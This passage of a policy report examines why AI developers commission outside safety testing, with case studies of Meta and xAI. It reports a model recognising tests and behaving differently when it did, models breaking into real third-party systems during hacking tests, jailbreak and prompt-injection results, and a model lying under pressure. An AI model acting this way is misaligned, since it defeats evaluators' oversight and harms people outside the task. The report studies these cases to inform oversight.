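Government contracts could also give developers a reason to test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments build auditing into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Although this is only a proposal, a company that hopes to sell to a defence ministry might start testing before any rule requires it.

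Partnership with governments may explain some things that fear of AI explains poorly, such as why US testers got early access to Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI didn't. The model was equally dangerous in both countries, but the two governments may have been offering Anthropic different things. But a company worried about AI risk might also drop one tester because it was short of time.

### Customers, insurers and the meaning of silence

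A hospital that buys an AI model can't see how carefully the developer built it. If some models are safe and others aren't, the hospital will offer less for all of them to cover the risk of getting an unsafe one. The developer of a safe model then loses money, so it may pay an outsider to inspect the model and vouch for it. Economists explain financial audits in much the same way, arguing that a company pays for one because investors would otherwise demand better terms to make up for their uncertainty.

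Insurers have more reason than most customers to read an inspection report closely, since they pay when something goes wrong. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories, and makers of good equipment used it to distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to have similar reasons to submit to audits, and propose that companies selling to governments be required to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks.

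If buyers think carefully enough, even developers of unsafe models may have to accept outside testing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose four developers each sell a model to hospitals. If the hospitals knew how safe each model was, they would pay $100 million, $80 million, $60 million and $40 million for them. Each developer knows how safe its own model is and could prove it with a free outside test.

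If nobody tests, the hospitals pay every developer the average, $70 million. The developer of the safest model therefore tests and gets $100 million. The average for the other three is now $60 million, so the developer of the $80 million model tests too. The average for the last two is then $50 million, so the developer of the $60 million model also tests. The fourth developer can still choose not to test, but everyone can then infer that its model is the least safe.

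Now suppose the test costs $15 million, including the delay. The best two developers still gain from it. The third doesn't test, because testing would leave it with $45 million after the cost, less than the $50 million it gets by staying silent with the fourth. A modest cost is enough to deter some developers from testing but not others, even if all four chief executives have identical views on AI risk.

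The argument fails if the hospitals can't tell a good test from a bad one. Say a shallow test costs $1 million, finds nothing wrong with any of the models, and produces a report that looks just like the one from the $15 million deep test. All four developers buy the shallow test, because a company without a report would stand out. The hospitals see four clean reports and go back to paying everyone $70 million. The developer of the safest model would get the same price with the deep test, so it has no reason to pay for it.

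Evaluators may also be tempted to be lenient. Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that a certifier earns more by selling its services to the seller than to the buyer, which helps explain why sellers so often choose and pay their own certifiers. Dranove and Jin describe vehicle inspectors who may pass cars that should fail, because a reputation for leniency attracts customers. AI evaluators who need a developer's goodwill to test its next model face a similar temptation.

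Even with honest evaluators, unravelling requires buyers to notice that a company has said nothing and to assume the worst. Often they don't, and restaurants have generally kept their hygiene reports private until regulation forced them to publish. Bad news can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. An AI company might similarly worry that a frightening report on its model would put customers off AI altogether.

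DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not said whether outsiders test their models. If unravelling were working, buyers would assume the worst about this silence and the three developers should be losing sales. Their continued silence suggests that their customers either don't treat it as a bad sign or care more about other things, such as price. Customers probably push some developers towards testing, but mainly those whose buyers are cautious and know what a good test looks like.

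### What testing costs

The incentives account also has to explain why companies don't test, and the most obvious reason is delay. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra launched only eight days apart, far less than the European code's 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that waits while its rival launches may lose customers permanently, and delay does more harm when the race is closer.

Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's evaluations takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few people have both skill in testing models and knowledge of a field such as biology.

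Outside testers may leak sensitive information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a related practice, outside checks on whether a company follows its own safety rules. It warns of such leaks, of damage to a company's reputation from inaccurate results, and of employees censoring themselves when watched. Other industries manage these problems by choosing competent reviewers and monitoring them, so the risks seem to justify careful testing more than avoiding it.

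Tests can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models broke into a real website during an outside evaluation because the evaluator had mistakenly connected the test to the internet.

Outside testing can increase a company's legal risk. Suppose testers report that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, the company releases it anyway, and somebody uses it to hurt people. The victims' lawyers can use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Without the test, the company could argue that it didn't know. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that a duty to disclose can lead sellers to find out less. For example, a drug company that must publish every study of side effects might run fewer studies. The law can also encourage testing, since a company that used good testers and acted on their findings can show that it took reasonable care. Which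 effect is stronger depends on whether courts penalize companies for failing to learn of a danger as well as for ignoring one they knew about.

Developers of open-weight models also have less incentive to use outside testing. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so a test showing that the safeguards work is less useful. Nobody can undo the release, so a bad result leaves the developer with a harder choice between withholding the model and releasing it unchanged. And since others run the model, some customers and insurers who might have demanded a test from the developer will turn to the people running it instead.

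The beliefs account implies the opposite, that a leader who fears catastrophe should want more testing for a model that nobody can recall after release. OpenAI's treatment of its open-weight model gpt-oss falls between the two. The company retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and invited outsiders to review the methods and results. It didn't ask them to repeat the work, which needed equipment and skills that are rare outside the large developers. The reviewers' advice changed the final retraining process, but their work was independent review, not outside testing as this report defines it. Any developer that stops releasing open weights, as Meta has begun to do, loses some of these reasons not to test.

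### The reasons developers give

Developers rarely say in public that they are trying to prevent a law. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments guard against blind spots and against the company confirming what it already thinks, and that OpenAI wants to build trust in its evaluations and safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI described its testers as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company hopes its advice will help inform emerging standards. The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside testing: confirming the developer's own work, trying methods the developer didn't use, and adding expertise or staff.

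| Stated reason | Given by | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding blind spots and avoiding self-confirmation | OpenAI | Beliefs, if the company fears what it might have missed |
| Trying methods the developer didn't use | Frontier Model Forum | Beliefs, for the same reason |
| Confirming the developer's own results | OpenAI's survey answer, Frontier Model Forum | Either, depending on who needs convincing |
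| Building trust in evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI | Incentives |
| Informing emerging standards | OpenAI | Incentives |
| Adding scarce expertise or extra staff | Frontier Model Forum | Either, since it makes testing more useful whatever the motive |

The reasons in the first two rows are weaker evidence for the beliefs account than they seem, because a company that cares only about lawsuits would also want to know what its staff have missed. The reasons that fit the incentives account are slightly more informative, because a company trying to sound noble would not need to mention them, although "trust" and "standards" are not embarrassing to mention. A leader worried about AI risk might also want good standards for the whole industry. These statements show that OpenAI is willing to admit to both kinds of motive, but not which one it would act on if they conflicted.

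### Where the two accounts part

If incentives decide how much outside testing developers use, we should expect similar amounts from developers with similar customers, governments and competitors, even if their leaders disagree about the danger. We should also expect a company to start testing when some outside group begins to reward it, choose testers whom that group respects, and test only as deeply as the group can check. When competition intensifies, testing should get shorter at every company, including those whose leaders talk most about catastrophe.

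The incentives account also depends on somebody being worried. Legislators threaten a law because they or their voters are afraid, and insurers ask for tests because they expect claims. The two accounts differ over whose beliefs matter. If officials are alarmed and a chief executive isn't, the incentives account predicts that the company will use outside testing, while the beliefs account predicts that it will resist.

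The two accounts also differ over leaders who fear AI's risks but don't use outside testing. Such leaders are unsurprising if incentives decide, since their companies probably face high costs and little reward for testing. The beliefs account can explain them only if some other belief held them back.

If incentives decide which of the nine developers use outside safety testing, its use should depend on a developer's customers, its ties to governments and whether it releases open weights, rather than on its leaders' views. The comparison will be inconclusive if leaders' views are correlated with these incentives, as they might be if founders who worry about AI risk tend to build companies that sell to cautious customers.

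Timing may be more revealing. If a company starts outside testing soon after new pressure, under the same leader, that favours the incentives account, particularly if the company cuts back the testing once the pressure eases. But there is some lawsuit, contract or rumour of a law almost every month, so anyone who looks for an incentive after the fact will find one. The incentives account is therefore only worth checking if its supporters say beforehand which pressure should matter to which company.

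## Meta: did outside testing grow because the leaders changed?

Meta seems to be the best case for the beliefs account, but its change of leaders is only one possible reason it reported more outside safety work. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. A year later Meta released Muse Spark and named eight outside organisations that had worked on its safety. In between, Meta lost its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who is probably the best-known critic of predictions of AI doom. Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of superintelligence, took charge of its models. However, LeCun had much less say over Llama than this explanation needs, and much else changed at Meta in the same twelve months.

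### LeCun's case against catastrophe

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is sceptical of language models, not of AI in general. These models learn mainly from text and, in his view, understand the physical world less well than a cat does. In talks from 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason to expect little of them. Suppose each token (a word or part of a word) has a chance e of taking an answer off track, and the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. A system like that couldn't carry out a long plan, including one to take over the world.

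The weak point is the assumption that the model can't recover from a mistake. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives evidence against this assumption from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from human competitions. Muse Spark solved more of them when Meta gave it more tokens and hours, and some of the harder ones took well over 100,000 tokens of output. If errors compounded at a fixed rate, those attempts would have failed long before the end. However, Meta allowed up to 100 guesses at each answer, which suits a model that can try again.

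LeCun thinks that more capable machines are coming, but that their designers can make them safe. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that best meet its objectives. The designers would hard-wire some of these objectives so that the system couldn't learn to change them. For a household robot, one might be not to swing its arms near people while holding a knife. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have also argued that humans want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to.

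Critics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell reply that a machine doesn't need a desire for power to be dangerous, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. They also think the hard part is writing down the right objectives. A more immediate problem for Meta is that LeCun's argument doesn't cover Llama and Muse Spark, which are language models without the hard-wired objectives he has in mind. He is calm about such models because he considers them weak, and that reason becomes less convincing as they improve.

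LeCun expects AI to become safe gradually, as jet engines did when engineers made them reliable over decades of use and repair. That comparison is compatible with outside testing, which aviation already requires, and he has objected much more to regulating research than to regulating products. Somebody who shares his views could happily pay for outside tests but wouldn't feel much urgency about them.

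LeCun's views on open release are more of an obstacle. He worries that a few companies will control the systems through which everyone gets information, and he wants anyone to be able to download and examine a model. He has also argued that a chatbot gives a would-be bioweapon maker little that a search engine doesn't. On this view, publishing the weights is a kind of outside test, with thousands of unpaid testers. But Meta can't fix the faults they find in copies that people have already downloaded.

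### Who made the decisions

LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and stopped running it in 2018 to become chief AI scientist. FAIR built the first Llama, which came out in February 2023. Meta then gave the work to GenAI, a separate product group that LeCun didn't manage, and GenAI built Llama 2, 3 and 4. In October 2025 he wrote on X that he had been only very indirectly involved in the first Llama and had played no technical part in the later ones. He did take credit for pushing Meta to release Llama 2 openly.

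So LeCun mainly influenced openness. That could have reduced testing indirectly, since open release weakens some of a developer's reasons to test, but other people were responsible for choosing evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg made the final decisions on releases, and he announced the open-release policy and defended it in his own name.

Zuckerberg's public position on AI risk has changed. In 2017 he called people who promote doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a change in their abilities made doing so irresponsible. That July, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them. A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety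 concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

This is a real change of emphasis, though his 2024 exception already allowed for it. It also came as Meta was spending heavily to catch up with its competitors and had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself. The letter could therefore reflect greater worry about AI risk or a wish to sell access.

Wang had stated his views publicly before he joined Meta. He founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. In January 2025 he took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. In March he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper warns that terrorists could use AI to build biological weapons and that people could lose control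 of advanced systems. It proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

Wang is therefore both worried about AI and keen to win, which could lead him either to test more or to rush. But he had run a company that sold evaluations, so he presumably thought outside tests could find problems.

Wang also had the authority to act on this. Meta lists its Chief AI Officer, who is Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the two key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings. The report's contact for questions is Summer Yue, who had led safety research at Scale. This fits the beliefs account, in which a leader's worries shape a company's practice through staff who share them.

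### Outsiders before Muse Spark

Meta had used outside testers on earlier models. For Llama 2, in 2023, it reported that more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, had tried to make the model misbehave. Some tests checked whether it would help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta worked with weapons experts on a study in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some with only the internet. The model made no significant difference to the quality of the plans.

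Meta didn't name the vendors or publish their findings separately, so it is hard to say how much of this meets this report's definition of outside testing, though some of it probably does. The "not mentioned" entry for Llama 4 may therefore reflect a low point in what Meta disclosed, and the change in 2026 is smaller than the jump from zero to eight organisations suggests.

Meta also had a policy on catastrophic risk before Wang arrived. In February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released Llama 4 two months later, and the framework evidently hadn't led it to name any outside testers.

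### What the outsiders did on Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the model on 8 April 2026 as the first from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang leads. The full safety report is dated 28 April, so people were already using the model before the public could read the detailed results. Meta had also given early versions to a small percentage of users before the main launch, with chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

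Irregular's work is the easiest to assess because both Irregular and Meta have described it. Irregular ran 27 single-skill hacking challenges and ten longer scenarios requiring a complete attack, with 20 attempts at each. Muse Spark solved 19 of the 27 challenges at least once and completed none of the ten scenarios. Irregular used its own private challenges and its own software for running the model. Meta then repeated the challenges with Meta's software and found no significant difference.

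Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls the work a new collaboration and concludes that the model "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". So Meta did add a tester it hadn't worked with before, at least for hacking.

Other outsiders found problems. A team of human attackers discovered a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them before launch. In a prompt-injection test from Gray Swan, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% or less for the three competing models. Meta published this result but didn't treat it as a reason to delay the launch, because the version it released couldn't yet use the connected tools that such attacks exploit.

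Biology and chemistry are harder to judge. Muse Spark would probably reach Meta's "high risk" level without safeguards, the company concluded, meaning it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The model scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, compared with 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta and Faculty, a British AI company, also wrote tests based on the steps that usually stop an attacker. A version of Muse Spark without refusal training gave potentially useful answers to 10 of the 15 chemical tasks and 8 of the 16 biological ones.

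But Meta ran those tests itself, on an isolated computer cluster, and the four biosecurity firms on its list worked as consultants. Outsiders may therefore have done little of their own testing in the area where Meta rated its model most dangerous. The safety report doesn't make clear whether any of the four firms had access to the version without refusal training.

Scale AI is on the list, but it wouldn't count as financially independent of Meta, which bought 49% of the company in June 2025 in the deal that brought Wang to Meta. Outsiders also don't always run the tests they build. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a test that the university developed with Scale, but Meta's own scientists ran it.

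That leaves Apollo Research and Irregular as the strongest examples. Neither is a government body, and Meta was late to join US government testing.

### A model that suspected it was being tested

Apollo tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) that Apollo had seen in any model. Muse Spark often called Apollo's scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Good results from such a model are less reassuring because it might behave differently when it doesn't recognize a test.

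Meta followed up with its own tests. The model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests. Meta found evidence that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision, and most used public material, which the model might have recognised.

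Muse Spark almost never voiced suspicion during those tests, which is fairly good evidence that it wasn't hiding an ability to make weapons. It is weaker evidence that the model is honest, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible. Meta also did the follow-up itself, so the reassuring findings have had less outside scrutiny than the worrying ones.

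Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of test isn't enough, because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model can't examine. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Meta's testing of Muse Spark falls well short of that, as does every other developer's testing described so far.

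Meta put Apollo's finding in the summary at the front of its report. A company that only wanted to say it had used outside testers would have had reason to make the finding less prominent, so this is slight evidence that Meta was sincere. But the finding didn't delay the launch, so Meta lost little by publishing it. A finding that would have delayed the launch by three months would have been a better test of Meta's motives.

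### What else changed in the same year

| Date | Change | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Critics accuse Meta of manipulating Llama 4's test results | A wish for results from somebody else |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI and puts Wang in charge of a new laboratory | New beliefs near the top, and new safety staff |
| September 2025 | California passes a disclosure law | More testing, or only more reporting of it |
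| End of 2025 | LeCun leaves | Little, since he didn't run Llama |
| April 2026 | Meta keeps Muse Spark's weights private | Safeguards that users can't strip out, and so are worth testing |
| April 2026 | Meta rates Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards | A larger danger to look for, whoever is in charge |

The timing makes LeCun's departure a poor explanation for the growth in outside testing. Meta had been building Muse Spark for several months before he left, and its safety team had already started to publish more. In September 2025 FAIR, the laboratory LeCun had founded, released an open-weight programming model called Code World Model. Meta's safety staff tested it for catastrophic risks and misaligned tendencies and published a report on the results. Meta ran these tests itself, so they don't show that outside testing had grown, but they do show that neither LeCun's presence nor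 open weights prevented the new staff from taking such risks seriously.

Wang's arrival fits much better, since Muse Spark was the first flagship model built under him. The reason he was hired also supports the beliefs account. Fee and his co-authors argued that companies pick leaders whose style they already want, which makes it hard to credit the leader with what follows. But Zuckerberg seems to have hired Wang mainly to catch up after Llama 4's poor reception. If so, the extra safety testing was a by-product of the appointment, and Wang's own views and contacts are a more plausible cause than if Zuckerberg had wanted a cautious manager.

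Meta also changed which risks it covers. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it replaced its 2025 framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in which it adds a section on loss of control and promises a safety report for its frontier models. Loss of control is Apollo's specialty and the risk LeCun found least believable, so the addition seems to come from people with different beliefs, but it may also be a response to California law. The law, which Ziosi (2026) examines in *Trust but Verify*, counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and it took effect three months before Meta's new framework.

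Demand from business customers doesn't explain the April tests well. Muse Spark launched only in Meta's own assistant, and outside developers couldn't build products on it until version 1.1 in July. But customers may have influenced what Meta fixed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the success rate of attacks in Gray Swan's test fell from 6.1% for the earlier model to 0.3%. In April, Meta had treated this weakness as a future problem, but it had largely fixed it by the time it was selling a product the weakness could affect. Ordinary engineering progress could explain some of the improvement.

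Meta may also have wanted outside testing to repair its credibility. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta executive, who has since left, denied in April 2025 that the company had trained an earlier model on test questions. In January 2026, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team behind Llama 4 had "fudged" its results a little, which gave the accusers some support. That history gives Meta good reason to let Irregular run private challenges that Meta couldn't have trained on. But the accusations were mostly about how capable Llama 4 was, so testing whether Muse Spark deceives people does little to answer them.

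The "high risk" rating complicates both accounts, because some of the growth in testing may have happened because the model was more capable. In the decision rule, a more capable model raises p, the perceived chance of a serious hidden hazard, even if the leaders' general outlook hasn't changed. A model that scores nearly twice as high on practical virology would worry almost any executive more. LeCun's claim that chatbots add little to a search engine was easier to believe of Llama 4 than of Muse Spark.

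These causes are hard to separate because Meta released no flagship model between April 2025 and April 2026. A model released in October 2025 would have come after Wang's arrival but before the California law took effect. If Meta had used Apollo and Irregular to test it, the law would be a weaker explanation, and if Meta had used no outside testers, Wang's arrival would be a weaker one. Instead, the comparison is between one release before all these changes and one after. Even the evidence from the earlier release is uncertain, because Meta may have used outside testers without disclosing it before the law required companies to describe such testing.

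The change in leaders probably explains only part of the growth in outside testing. Wang and the staff he brought probably influenced which evaluators Meta chose and how much attention it gave to deception and loss of control. The law and the more dangerous model would probably have led to some outside testing, or at least some disclosure, under almost any chief AI officer. There is little reason to think LeCun's departure made much difference. Because Zuckerberg was in control throughout, the case gives no direct evidence about what happens when control passes from a founder to someone else.

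### Did Meta keep using outside testers?

Meta continued to use outside help with testing after Muse Spark, but it didn't repeat every test for each release. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version released in June that reasons for longer and uses several copies of the model at once. Meta ran only some of its earlier tests on this version, with help from the same four biosecurity consultants. It assumed that the version was no better at hacking than the original, since users could reach it only through a chat window. The reduced testing was defensible for a variant of an existing model. For version 1.1 in July, which outside developers could connect to their own tools, Meta again reported that outside testers had attacked the model.

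Then an outside test caused an accident. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test. Irregular had set up the test incorrectly and left the model connected to the internet, as *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) and other articles reported. Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, sent Zuckerberg a long list of questions about the test, including whether Meta's staff had monitored it live and who could approve the use of a model with weaker safeguards.

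An accident like this makes outside testing riskier for the developer, which gets the blame for its evaluator's mistake. But the senator's letter could also encourage outside testing, because it calls for federal testing standards, and a company expecting those would want experienced testers. Continuing with outside hacking tests would be better evidence of Meta's commitment than anything it did in April, when using Irregular had brought it only benefits. If Meta stopped, the reason could still be concern for safety, at least until somebody fixed the test environment.

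Meta's next flagship came about ten weeks after the disclosure. *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a larger model for outside developers and paying subscribers, with a separate evaluation report. It is unclear whether Irregular or any other outside evaluator tested the model before release, so the accident doesn't yet show whether Meta's commitment would survive a setback.

Meta also returned to open weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that when Muse Wonder came out, the company hadn't said whether it would publish the weights, a choice that affects its paperwork in Europe. Nine days later, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary but was releasing a different model, Muse Spark Open, for anyone to download. Wang cited security and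 performance.

Unlike the original, Muse Spark Open needs to be tested against attackers who retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta left such attacks out of its April testing on the grounds that users had no access to the weights. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can try such an attack, so the April results, including those from Apollo and Irregular, show little about how dangerous it could become.

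## xAI: a founder who warns of catastrophe and a thin testing record

At xAI, a leader's fear of catastrophe has not been enough to produce extensive outside testing. Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, and he controls the company, unlike LeCun, who had strong opinions but little say over Meta's releases. Yet xAI has reported outside safety testers for only some versions of its Grok models, and it has published very little about what they found.

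### What Musk has said and supported

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and two months later he told an audience at MIT that developing it was like summoning a demon. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the non-profit that now grades xAI in the AI Safety Index, and that December he helped found OpenAI. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Both times he thought a good outcome was more likely.

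Musk has also specifically called for outside scrutiny. The open letter he signed in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for independent outside experts to audit developers' safety protocols. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, he wanted a "third-party referee" who could watch the leading companies and sound the alarm. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor later vetoed it.

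Musk incorporated xAI in the same month as the pause letter, so critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. His support for SB 1047 is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because the bill could have bound xAI too. Still, a rule that binds every developer is easier to accept than testing when competitors don't.

By 2026 Musk was talking less about stopping AI and more about giving it good values. In February he told Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are. In July he promoted Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also sees truth-seeking as a route to safety, and has argued since 2023 that an AI that wants to understand the universe would keep humans around because they are an interesting part of it.

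### The dispute over Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the reaction. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also objected. Both men worked for competitors, but they had a point, since xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' abilities and its risk assessments.

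Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who had written about superintelligence with Alexandr Wang, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Users, meanwhile, had found that when asked for its opinion on a political subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views first, a problem that testers might have caught. xAI said that the model was trying to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions.

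xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, six weeks after the model. In it, xAI identified Grok 4's expert-level ability in biology as the area of highest concern. It also cited third-party tests as evidence that the model was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. The first version of the card credited those tests to UK AISI. Within two days xAI had removed the name, without explanation, and kept the conclusion.

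Later in 2025 xAI described much more extensive testing in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. It said that unnamed outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks and finished before the model was broadly used inside the company. It said the testers had access to a helpful-only or base version of the model, and that their last round of tests was on the version xAI released. OpenAI reported giving outsiders at most three weeks with GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported at most five with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going by the companies' own answers, Grok 4 had some of the best outside testing of any model in that edition of the index.

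xAI didn't mention these tests in July, when researchers were calling the company reckless, and it is unclear why. One possible reason is that the tests were long but narrow. Testers can use a helpful-only model to measure what a model can do, but not whether its safeguards work. Grok 4's safeguards were evidently weak, since in the week after the card appeared, the model still answered a plain request for a procedure to make the nerve agent sarin.

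The episode also shows that xAI's silence about testing is weaker evidence of no testing than another company's would be, because xAI apparently had five weeks of tests that it didn't mention until it received a survey.

### Later versions of Grok

| Model | Outside safety testing that xAI disclosed | Findings it published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Unnamed testers, more than five weeks | One conclusion, about hacking |
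| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | None specified | None |
| Grok 4.20 (card dated April 2026) | Unnamed testers, on refusals, deception and scheming | None |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | None mentioned | None |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Unnamed testers, on hacking | That they agreed with xAI's own results |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index understates this record because it assessed Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) relies on the company's own refusal tests, reused from Grok 4. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated eight weeks before the index's cut-off, describes outside evaluators who attacked an early version of the model to see what it would refuse, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception and scheming.

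xAI left those evaluators' findings out of the card, although it published some unflattering results of its own. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, for example, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. A company that was simply hiding bad news would have left that out too. The evaluators may have wanted privacy, or xAI may have thought their findings on an early version were out of date.

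By the summer, xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated six days after the model's release, credits outside firms with measuring how well the model writes code but mentions no outside safety testers. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators received a version without restrictions and corroborated the company's results on hacking.

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI also thanked 14 organisations by name for running benchmarks. Nearly all of them measured the model's usefulness, for example at legal work or designing mechanical parts. Scale AI, an exception, tested whether Grok refused radiological and nuclear requests. The evaluators who checked the hacking results remain anonymous. One may be a government body that prefers not to be named, since xAI signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026.

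There is no sign of an outside check on Grok 4.6 in biology, where one would have been especially useful. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and xAI concluded that it would give limited help to someone already trained. Meta's Muse Spark scored 49.7% on what appears to be the same test, and Meta concluded that it would probably be "high risk" without safeguards. The companies may have run the test differently, and Meta also used other evidence. An outside evaluator could have helped settle which of these very different conclusions was right.

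SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a larger model with the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". It is unclear whether anyone outside the company tested those safeguards.

### The founder's fear and the company's policy

On the beliefs account, a worried leader hires worried staff, who then write testing into the company's policy. This doesn't seem to have happened at xAI. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published six months after Musk's 20% estimate, described loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It said that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller information, so a release without outside testing wouldn't break the policy.

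xAI did get outside advice. SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the US standards agency NIST and a consortium of biologists helped it identify the steps in making a weapon where Grok should refuse to help. SecureBio also helped write questions to check whether it does refuse. But this is consulting, like the work of the biosecurity firms on Muse Spark.

The framework also presents Grok's presence on X as a way to find risks, because xAI can watch how the public uses the model and respond quickly. This argument resembles LeCun's case for open release, but monitoring public use is not a substitute for testing before release.

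xAI broke one of its own limits about a week after setting it. The framework allows a release if the model lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, but the framework contained no such exception.

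xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier policy on the last day of that year, still includes third-party review among its measures. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute nevertheless found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It gave xAI an F overall and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

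### Explanations that would save the beliefs account

Defenders of the beliefs account can reply that Musk fears AI but lacks some other belief that testing requires. That reply needs its own evidence, and it is more convincing if someone who knew Musk's views could have predicted the result before Grok 4 came out.

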